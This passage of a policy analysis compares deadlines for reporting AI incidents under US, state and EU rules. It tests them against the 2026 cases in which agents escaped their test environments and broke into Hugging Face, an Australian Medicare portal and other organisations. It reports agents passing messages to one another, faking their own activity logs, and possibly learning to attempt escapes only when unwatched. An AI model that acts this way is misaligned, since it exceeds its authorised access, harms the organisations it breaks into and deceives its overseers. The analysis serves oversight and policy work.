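Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day and had taken no further action by early September. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. Neither bill appears to have left committee.

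The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows New York's wording but drops the option to count the 72 hours from a determination, so a slow internal decision would not extend the deadline.

The bill also drops most of the requirements for harm. Theft of weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, and so would deception that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. This would cover many of the near misses that the state laws leave out. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so developers and officials could disagree about whether it includes a model that briefly gets out of its test environment and does nothing else.

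Under the FRONTIER Act, a dangerous capability could trigger a different 72-hour deadline, for outside inspectors instead of developers. The largest developers would have to hire these inspectors, which would be licensed verification organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an organisation that found a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's use. Developers with less than $5 billion in revenue or $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have no such inspector.

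The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) goes further by making the capability itself reportable. A developer would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a model that could materially help someone attack important software, or help people acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that they could not otherwise obtain. The same deadline would apply to evidence that a model could greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believed this could have serious implications for public safety or national security.

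The seven days run from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred". That wording fits an event such as a theft better than a capability, which, like a condition discovered in a nuclear plant, has no obvious moment of occurrence. A developer may test a model for weeks, with each result making a dangerous capability look a little more likely, and would have to decide which result was enough to start the seven days.

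The bill also covers near misses, but only those in which something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. This trigger can apply, for example, when a model provides instructions for making a weapon and the user turns out to have no interest in following them. It doesn't apply when a filter blocks the instructions, which keeps routine blocked requests out of the reports.

Commerce would have to set a shorter deadline for reporting imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm, and could shorten the seven-day deadline for other reports. Congress did not allow CISA to shorten its 72-hour deadline. Commerce would also have to require developers to file supplemental reports as they learned more.

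Unlike the other American measures, this bill gives the government a deadline after it receives a report. Commerce would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders of a report involving an imminent or ongoing risk, and 30 days to pass on supplemental reports. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for informing Congress of a less urgent first report, which may be a drafting error. This duty covers only Congress, so it wouldn't guarantee a warning to other developers or to anyone in danger.

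The differences between triggers can matter more than the differences in days. Suppose all these measures were in force together, and at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer confirmed that someone had stolen a model's weights. The reports would be due as follows:

| Measure | Report due |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Thursday 4 March |
| EU Code of Practice | Saturday 6 March |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Monday 8 March |
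| New York and California | No report unless death or injury results |

If the developer learned on 20 March that the thieves had used the model in an attack that injured someone, its report to New York would be due on 23 March and its report to California on 4 April.

### Where the numbers came from

California drew openly on other sectors when it decided to require reports, but not when it chose the deadline. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed to reporting systems for aircraft incidents, vehicle defects, vaccine reactions and cyberattacks. It listed four choices in designing such a system: which events to report, what information to include, who must report, and who receives the reports. The list doesn't include a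 deadline, and the chapter on reporting suggests no number of days or hours.

SB 53 already had the 15-day deadline when a state Assembly committee examined it in July 2025. The bill summary in the committee's analysis, *CalCompute* (2025), gives no reason for the number. The committee then added the 24-hour tier, one of several amendments that the analysis presents as drawing on the expert report. But Bommasani and colleagues had suggested asking for more documentation in more serious cases, not setting a 24-hour limit.

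Between July and September, legislators narrowed three of the reporting triggers but kept the 15-day deadline. The July version covered stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, loss of control that damaged property, and deception that didn't show an increased risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the new requirement for actual harm among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The expert report partly supports that change, because it recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that useful reports wouldn't get lost among trivial ones.

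New York also kept its 72-hour deadline when it amended its law to adopt California's narrower definition of a reportable event. The original version required developers to report events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, including some autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

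In the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature found that timely reports were essential so that authorities would know promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". That reason would justify a deadline of 24 hours or a week about as well as one of 72 hours. The 72-hour figure most likely comes from California's vetoed SB 1047, which had the same limit and nearly the same phrase about facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief. CIRCIA and Europe's GDPR had already made 72 hours familiar by then.

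An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule, part of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, allowed 15 days. The bill introduced about seven weeks later allowed 72 hours. Its sponsors introduced it in the same week that OpenAI linked its own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this may have influenced them. The sponsors' summary doesn't explain either number. The AI Incident Reporting Act also gives no reason for its seven-day limit. The FDA sets the same limit for reporting deaths in clinical trials, but there is no sign that the bill's drafters had it in mind.

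The EU's AI deadlines look more like a deliberate copy of those in its 2017 medical device regulation, which gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, ten days for a death and two days for a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act has the same three periods, and the Code of Practice adds only the five-day tier. The AI Act doesn't cite a source for these periods or explain why deadlines chosen for medical devices suit AI.

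The California and New York laws cover the same four kinds of incident and mostly the same companies, so neither the severity of the incidents nor the time needed to understand them can explain why one state's deadline is five times as long as the other's.

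## The 2026 AI incidents measured against these deadlines

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered computer systems without authorisation. They were working as agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and most were taking part in tests. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* that no such break-in had clearly met the California and New York definition of a critical safety incident. Applying the older industries' deadlines to these break-ins is therefore hypothetical, but the dates show which stages took up the time. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

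| Case | Event | Developer's first awareness | Determination | Notice to a victim or authority | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; European Commission by 21 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Unknown | 10 September | 24 September |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May–2 July | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission by 7 September | Early September |
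| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission by 30 July | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability (OpenAI) | No single date | Unknown | 1 September | Unknown | 7 August as a possibility; 1 September as a finding |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was an internal research model that it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents found a way out of the isolated test environment on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

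Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, which it had already done. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July.

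OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, and eight of those days were detection lag. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the interval at roughly ten days. OpenAI says the alert of 19 July showed no link to Hugging Face and that its staff found the link the next day.

OpenAI's staff had seen trouble before, though:

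- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led on-call staff to agents that were probing the internal network. The staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took it offline, and the next day they told the maker of its software about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

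OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner. It says the leaders responsible for security incidents did not yet understand that the agents were passing messages to one another. In the Twitter case, the Irish regulator refused to let poor internal communication extend a deadline. By that standard, OpenAI was arguably aware by late May that agents were escaping their limits, though the attack had not yet happened.

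An agent that takes over its developer's own server is a near miss, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report it. If a rule had covered it and the count had started on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. The length of the deadline would have mattered only if staff who saw no need to stop the test had still considered the event reportable and an authority had acted on the report within days.

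The dates of OpenAI's response come mainly from OpenAI, much as the dates in the drug study came from drug companies. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, and let METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, study how the agents behaved. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or remedied the incident. Mission Local says they studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Both periods end before the alert of 19 July.

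Hugging Face issued an initial notification and follow-up reports, though no AI law required them. Its first notice described access to limited internal data while it was still assessing the effect on customers. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face added a detailed timeline on 27 July and corrected a mistaken attribution to outside parties on 30 July. If it had waited until its account was complete, OpenAI might not have made the connection on 20 July.

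### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California office that receives developers' reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The agents injured nobody, which rules out the three triggers that require actual harm. The deception trigger could apply, because Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, not all evaluations as Mission Local describes, and this test measured hacking skill. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the faked logs showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement.

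At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The law's reporting triggers are so narrow that a developer could comply fully and never file a report, as electricity companies apparently could in 2016. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

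California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued OpenAI by other means. His office opened a formal investigation in September and soon afterwards demanded more information (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law, and alleging that it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

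According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the new lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it stonewalled the investigation. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If the figure is right, an investigation brought it to light, and officials relying on mandatory incident reports might not have heard of any of these cases.

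### What OpenAI told the European Commission

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before going public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI therefore told the Commission, which includes the AI Office, by 21 July, though the exact date is unknown. The Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from 20 July, expired on 25 July, so OpenAI was on time if the Code covered the incident and the briefing counted as a report.

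The European Commission considered the information that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It asked both companies for details about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of their models, but had announced no finding of a breach by then. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office had sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, on the same subjects and without naming the recipients. It is unclear whether these were the requests Hardwareluxx describes.

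Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. Fischer and Presta argue that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover a break-in that caused no death, injury, serious property damage or infrastructure failure. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

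A second dispute concerns models still in testing, which the Act largely exempts. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act begins to apply when a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. OpenAI may also struggle to claim the exemption for one of the two models, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it sells GPT-5.6 to customers.

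The available information does not show whether OpenAI reported another European incident on time. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki as a noticeboard, and some tried to exploit its security flaws. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The confirmation came 67 days after the activity ended, so the report could have been prompt or two months late. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies' own announcements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

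### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got past the controls on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but the government said it had seen no personal information. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament put the access between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gave 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gave 18 July, which the documents contradict.

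After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email came 83 days after the access in either country's time, or 84 days counting from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email.

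Detection took up to 54 of those days, and determination and reporting together took at least 29. The documents do not give the date on which OpenAI decided to notify the government, so those two stages can't be separated. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. An initial notification is meant for sharing such findings while an investigation is still under way.

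OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia first saw it about 35 hours later, in a daily check. On 15 September they confirmed that the flaw was real, which means it had stayed open since June, and took the website offline that evening. The whole delay was therefore:

**54 days to detect + 29 days to decide and report + about 5½ days to act = about 88½ days**

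The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. Two days later the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. A government inquiry will also examine why Australia's own security agencies failed to detect the agent.

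In mid-September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing such cases. An Australian official's email, citing news reports, said its limits were six business days for incidents "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. If the longer limit had run from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before the email of 10 September. But if a limit begins when OpenAI considers an incident ready, the company controls when it starts, as an aircraft manufacturer does.

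### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It said a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The tests dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

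According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently in response to the Hugging Face incident. If the review began after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic took at most nine days to find, assess and publish the cases. It had failed to notice the earliest case for about three months, so on that timeline almost all of the delay came before detection.

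Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. If those two months began when Google first knew, it learned of the break-ins in about July, roughly two months after they happened. The laboratory may have known sooner, which would add another stage of delay, as with drug distributors.

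### Astra: a capability without an incident

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is a case where the thing to report was a capability. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported the statement in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September, 25 days later. It is not known when testers first saw signs of this capability.

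Those 25 days of determination time would have fitted within the 60 days that the NRC's Part 21 gives a nuclear supplier to evaluate a possible defect. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would allow only seven days from a developer's reasonable belief. If OpenAI's evidence on 7 August was enough to support that belief, the report would have been due on 14 August. If only the designation counted, it would have been due on 8 September, five days after OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers. The seven days could have started even earlier, because the bill does not use OpenAI's levels and a less capable model might also qualify.

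Because OpenAI made a public statement, officials could learn of the possibility on 7 August regardless of what the law required. A more secretive developer could have told nobody until the designation.

### The same cases against three deadlines

The next table compares each case with deadlines of one hour, 72 hours and 15 days. For Anthropic and Google, the elapsed time ends at public disclosure, because the dates they told the victims are unknown. For Astra, which has no date of occurrence, it ends at the designation.

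| Case and starting point | Time taken | 1 hour | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: start of the break-in | 9 days | Missed | 6 days late | Met |
| Hugging Face: alert at OpenAI | About 1 day | Almost certainly missed | Met | Met |
| Medicare: access to the portal | 83 days | Missed | 80 days late | 68 days late |
| Medicare: OpenAI's record of 12 August | 29 days | Missed | 26 days late | 14 days late |
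| Anthropic: earliest tests, in April | 91 to 120 days | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Anthropic: first awareness | Probably 9 days at most | Unknown | Unknown | Probably met |
| Google: break-ins in May | 93 to 152 days | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Google: first awareness | Probably nearly 2 months | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Astra: "cannot rule out" | 25 days | Missed | 22 days late | 10 days late |
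| Astra: designation | Same day | Unknown | Met | Met |

OpenAI could not have met a 72-hour deadline that started at either of its break-ins, because it did not yet know about them. The same was probably true of Anthropic and Google. Such a deadline might still push developers to monitor their agents more closely.

A 72-hour deadline counted from awareness of an incident would have made no difference at Hugging Face. In Australia, it would have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Halving the time OpenAI took to detect the access would have brought the warning forward by about 27 days. With both the deadline and the faster detection, the agency would have heard by about 19 July and could have closed the flaw nearly two months sooner.

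In the Hugging Face incident, a one-hour deadline would have gained at most about a day. In the first hour after the alert of 19 July, OpenAI could have reported only that agents had misused its own systems. But Hugging Face had already reported the incident to law enforcement, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. An authority with both reports might have connected them before the two companies did.

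## Which features transfer to frontier AI

OpenAI's warning to Services Australia was late, and nobody there read it for more than a day after it arrived. The usefulness of a short deadline therefore depends on what the recipient can do with the extra time.

### What an AI authority could do in an hour, a day or a fortnight

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that AI developers should report quickly, citing how fast governments have acted in emergencies. On 11 September 2001 the FAA closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Soviet officials evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl 36 hours after the accident began, and Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the one at Three Mile Island.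 These cases also suggest that early notice is not enough. The FAA could clear the skies because it already employed the controllers who direct aircraft, while the Soviet and Pennsylvania governments had to decide what to do and then organise it.

An AI authority could still do useful things in the first hour. Suppose a developer reports at 2 a.m. that its agents are inside a hospital's network. A duty officer could wake the hospital's security staff, ask the developer to shut the agents down, and ask the cloud provider to cut the agents' connection. The officer would need the right telephone numbers but little understanding of the model. Nobody could establish in an hour why the agents had attacked the hospital, or whether another model could help someone make a virus.

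Ordering an unwilling developer to stop would take longer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days at first and then for 90, but only after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill provides no money for the office that would receive the reports. The bill also doesn't require the office to pass most of them to the Secretary.

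Within a day, officials could question the developer's engineers, compare the report with others, and warn organisations that use the same vulnerable software. Within two weeks, they could have outside experts test the model, and could ask other developers whether their models behaved the same way.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want whoever receives the reports to be able to keep them confidential, understand them, act on them impartially, and have enough staff and legal power to respond. They expect governments to need considerable time to build this capacity.

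A short deadline also requires someone on duty to receive the report. If a developer phones at 10 p.m. on a Friday and the office opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, the message waits 59 hours. In that case, the office would hear the message no sooner under a one-hour deadline than under a two-day one. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time posts before allowing for holidays and sickness.

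A small AI office could share an existing reporting centre instead of running its own. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which Wei and Heim describe, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the right agency. It or a similar centre could take reports about AI if it could reach an AI specialist at night.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond, and recommends building the two together. Starting with a small desk and a short list of triggers makes more sense than delaying the duty until the authority is ready, because officials will find it hard to judge how many specialists they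 need before any reports arrive. Developers could use the Forum's advice to argue for such a delay.

### Sorting events by urgency

Ortega proposes that developers be required to notify a government agency of any AI incident that threatens national security immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. He argues that the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research are good templates because the worst accidents in those sectors could kill thousands of people within months, and the worst AI accidents may soon do the same. For example, American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment.

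The possibility of thousands of deaths is a good reason to have reporting rules, but it does not show which deadlines to copy. Severity explained little of the difference between the older industries' deadlines. Ortega also accepts that many AI incidents will not need immediate containment. If developers have to report those incidents within 24 hours as well, duty officers will have to separate the emergencies from the rest.

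Tiers avoid this and add little burden, so they transfer well. The NRC sorts reactor events by how soon it might need to act, and the same test can sort AI events. An agent still inside a hospital's network calls for a report within the hour. If the agent left last week, the hospital still needs to know today, because the flaw that let it in may still be open. A report of a worrying test result for an unreleased model can wait several days.

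The staff on duty must be able to tell which tier applies. Reactor rules can refer to events that show up on instruments, such as an automatic shutdown. AI rules can do the same for some events:

- an agent has logged in to a computer that the developer has no permission to use
- an agent has gained administrator control of one of the developer's own servers without authorisation
- a copy of a model's weights has left the developer's network

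Security logs can show some reportable events within minutes if someone is monitoring them. Deciding whether an event counts as "loss of control" or "materially increased catastrophic risk" requires a judgement that a tired engineer may not want to make alone.

Unclear wording also helps companies that would rather not report. Wei and Heim write that when federal safety officials did not make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, the companies denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers, and said the problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled its cars for the same problems that officials had identified. The EU's AI Act may lead to similar behaviour. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies complain that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague.

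The Frontier Model Forum is therefore right to ask for triggers specific enough for every company to apply in the same way. It also wants mandatory reporting to be narrow, but specific triggers do not require that, because a list of plainly described events can be both precise and fairly long. The old rule for electricity companies was narrow, and it missed attacks that had not yet disrupted the grid.

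### A brief first notice and a fuller report later

The two-stage report is the easiest feature to defend for AI because its supporters, including Wei and Heim, want nearly the same thing as the industry. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, since these produce unreliable reports. A first notice that leaves the cause blank meets that objection.

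*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes guidelines that give federal civilian agencies one hour to notify CISA of attacks on their computers. The guidelines moved root-cause analysis to the end of the process so that response teams would hear sooner. Under the EU's template for general-purpose AI models, developers similarly begin by reporting what they know and recording what is missing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

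California and New York require a first report but not a second. Even a compulsory second report will be of little use if the evidence is gone. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage, and the equivalent for an AI developer would include the agent's activity logs, its instructions, and the exact version of the model. In a September 2026 brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends that the rules specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. The Hugging Face incident supports both recommendations, because agents faked some of their logs and the victim didn't know whose agents they were. Dixon and Frase suggest automatic recorders, like those on aircraft, that would save a snapshot of the system during an incident, though they acknowledge that companies may worry about exposing trade secrets.

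Reports can also leak. A description of how an agent broke into a hospital could help criminals repeat the attack, and details of a biological test could be even more dangerous. Kolt and colleagues propose giving different information to different recipients, so a cybersecurity agency, for example, might receive details that other officials do not. Keeping the first notice short also helps. A developer can use it to report a biological concern about a model and name a contact, then share the details in a secure meeting.

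### When only the developer can see the event

Air traffic controllers see aircraft on their screens whether or not a pilot reports a problem. Justin Philip Flores, replying to an article on the website CircleID, pointed out that an AI regulator has no such view. He gave the example of ROME, an AI agent that escaped its limits at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A firewall detected the activity, but the team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident and traced it to their own agent only by comparing timestamps in two sets of records. The public learned of it through an anecdote in a long research paper.

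This difference affects some AI events much more than others. A break-in at another organisation leaves evidence with the victim. Hugging Face, for example, announced its incident before OpenAI did. A company that rents out computing power may also notice unusual traffic. But if a model deceives its engineers, or a test shows that it can help make a weapon, there may be no evidence outside the developer.

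Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose three sources of reports. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report harm themselves. Each source is meant to fill gaps left by the others. Their strongest evidence comes from health care, where they found that relying on voluntary reporting left some incidents unreported. States also recorded serious medical incidents differently, which made it hard to combine their figures nationally.

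The combination makes sense for AI products that millions of people use. But in a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a government agency. Developers would therefore need to collect complaints from the companies that build on their models as well as from their own customers. Reports from the public would also reveal almost nothing about events inside a laboratory.

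An authority needs some power to investigate on its own if it is to learn about those events. Resident inspectors have this power at nuclear plants. Dixon and Frase want an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents, and GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. According to the Canary Institute's analysis, the FRONTIER Act would give officials no power to demand documents or testimony about an incident, so they would have to rely on whatever further information the developer chose to provide.

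The same analysis describes how easily the executive branch can dissolve an investigating body that Congress has not created by law. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the executive branch set up in 2022, investigated a break-in at Microsoft and recommended changes. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while the board was investigating attacks on telephone companies.

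### Near misses when few companies report

The FDA can search millions of drug reports for a pattern. An AI authority may receive a few dozen reports a year from a handful of developers. Suppose five developers each report four harmful incidents a year, and one incident in ten comes from the same fault in the way they isolate their tests. The authority would expect to see two such cases among the 20 reports. The chance that it would see none is:

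**0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%**

If the developers also reported 180 near misses with the same mix of causes, the authority would expect 20 cases in all and would almost certainly see several. A hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found a similar imbalance, with 82% of reported safety incidents causing no harm and fewer than 1% causing major harm.

The calculation is too favorable to AI because it treats each report as separate evidence. One badly configured test can produce a thousand escape attempts in a night, all with the same cause. An authority should therefore group reports by cause instead of counting attempts. It will probably learn more from investigating one escape thoroughly, as the NTSB does with a crash, than from totals.

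GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and a developer's own use of its models. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that too many minor reports would hide serious ones and that companies would share less with one another if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems are usually voluntary but can be compulsory, and that researchers agree these systems should not punish people who report.

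The Forum's concern about volume would be justified if developers had to report every attempt that a filter blocked. It is weaker when reports cover only cases where an agent gets past a security barrier. There are so few developers that a staffed office could handle even several hundred such reports a year, since the NRC receives about 563 calls a year. Voluntary sharing also appears to have failed in the most important case so far. OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own servers days before they broke into Hugging Face, and no authority is known to have heard about the takeover in time.

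The Canary Institute's analysis raises a harder objection. It interprets the FRONTIER Act as requiring a report whenever a model escapes from its test environment, so a developer might train its models not to try to escape. If that worked, the number of reports would fall for a good reason. But the number would also fall if the training instead taught models to try only when nobody is watching.

Developers already have strong reasons to train against escapes, so keeping near misses secret would not remove this danger. But a reporting duty could make it worse if regulators treated a drop in reports as proof of safety. Regulators could reduce that risk by asking what the developer changed after each near miss and having outsiders test the new version.

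### Protection for people and companies that report

Aviation's voluntary reporting system, run by NASA, is the usual model for protected reporting. Wei and Heim note that it has received more than two million reports. They also describe an attempt to copy it for American railways, with NASA again receiving the reports. Having a neutral recipient was not enough to secure wide participation. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some left because they thought the system ineffective.

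AI may be closer to railways than to aviation in this respect. Wei and Heim point out that developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Reports would also be difficult to keep anonymous. A pilot is one of many thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report. Kolt and colleagues observe that the tests described in a report may be enough to identify the company.

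Developers have a reason to want legal protection for incident reports, because people who sue a company can demand its written records of harm (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, which collects public accounts of harm caused by AI, and hoped that companies would contribute. After eight years he concluded that the companies best able to explain AI failures are the most reluctant to write them down. Evidence from medicine suggests that legal protection would help. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

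GovAI recommends trial schemes that would protect developers who report early and candidly. Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the break-ins of summer 2026. Narrower protection might be acceptable. The government could bar the use of the report in lawsuits but let victims sue on other evidence, much as the FAA can still act against a pilot if it learns of the violation from another source. The government could also reduce the penalty for a breach that the developer reported promptly, but not for one it concealed.

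Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found that details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. The Forum says the agreement led to concrete safety improvements in its first year, but it gives no examples that outsiders could check.

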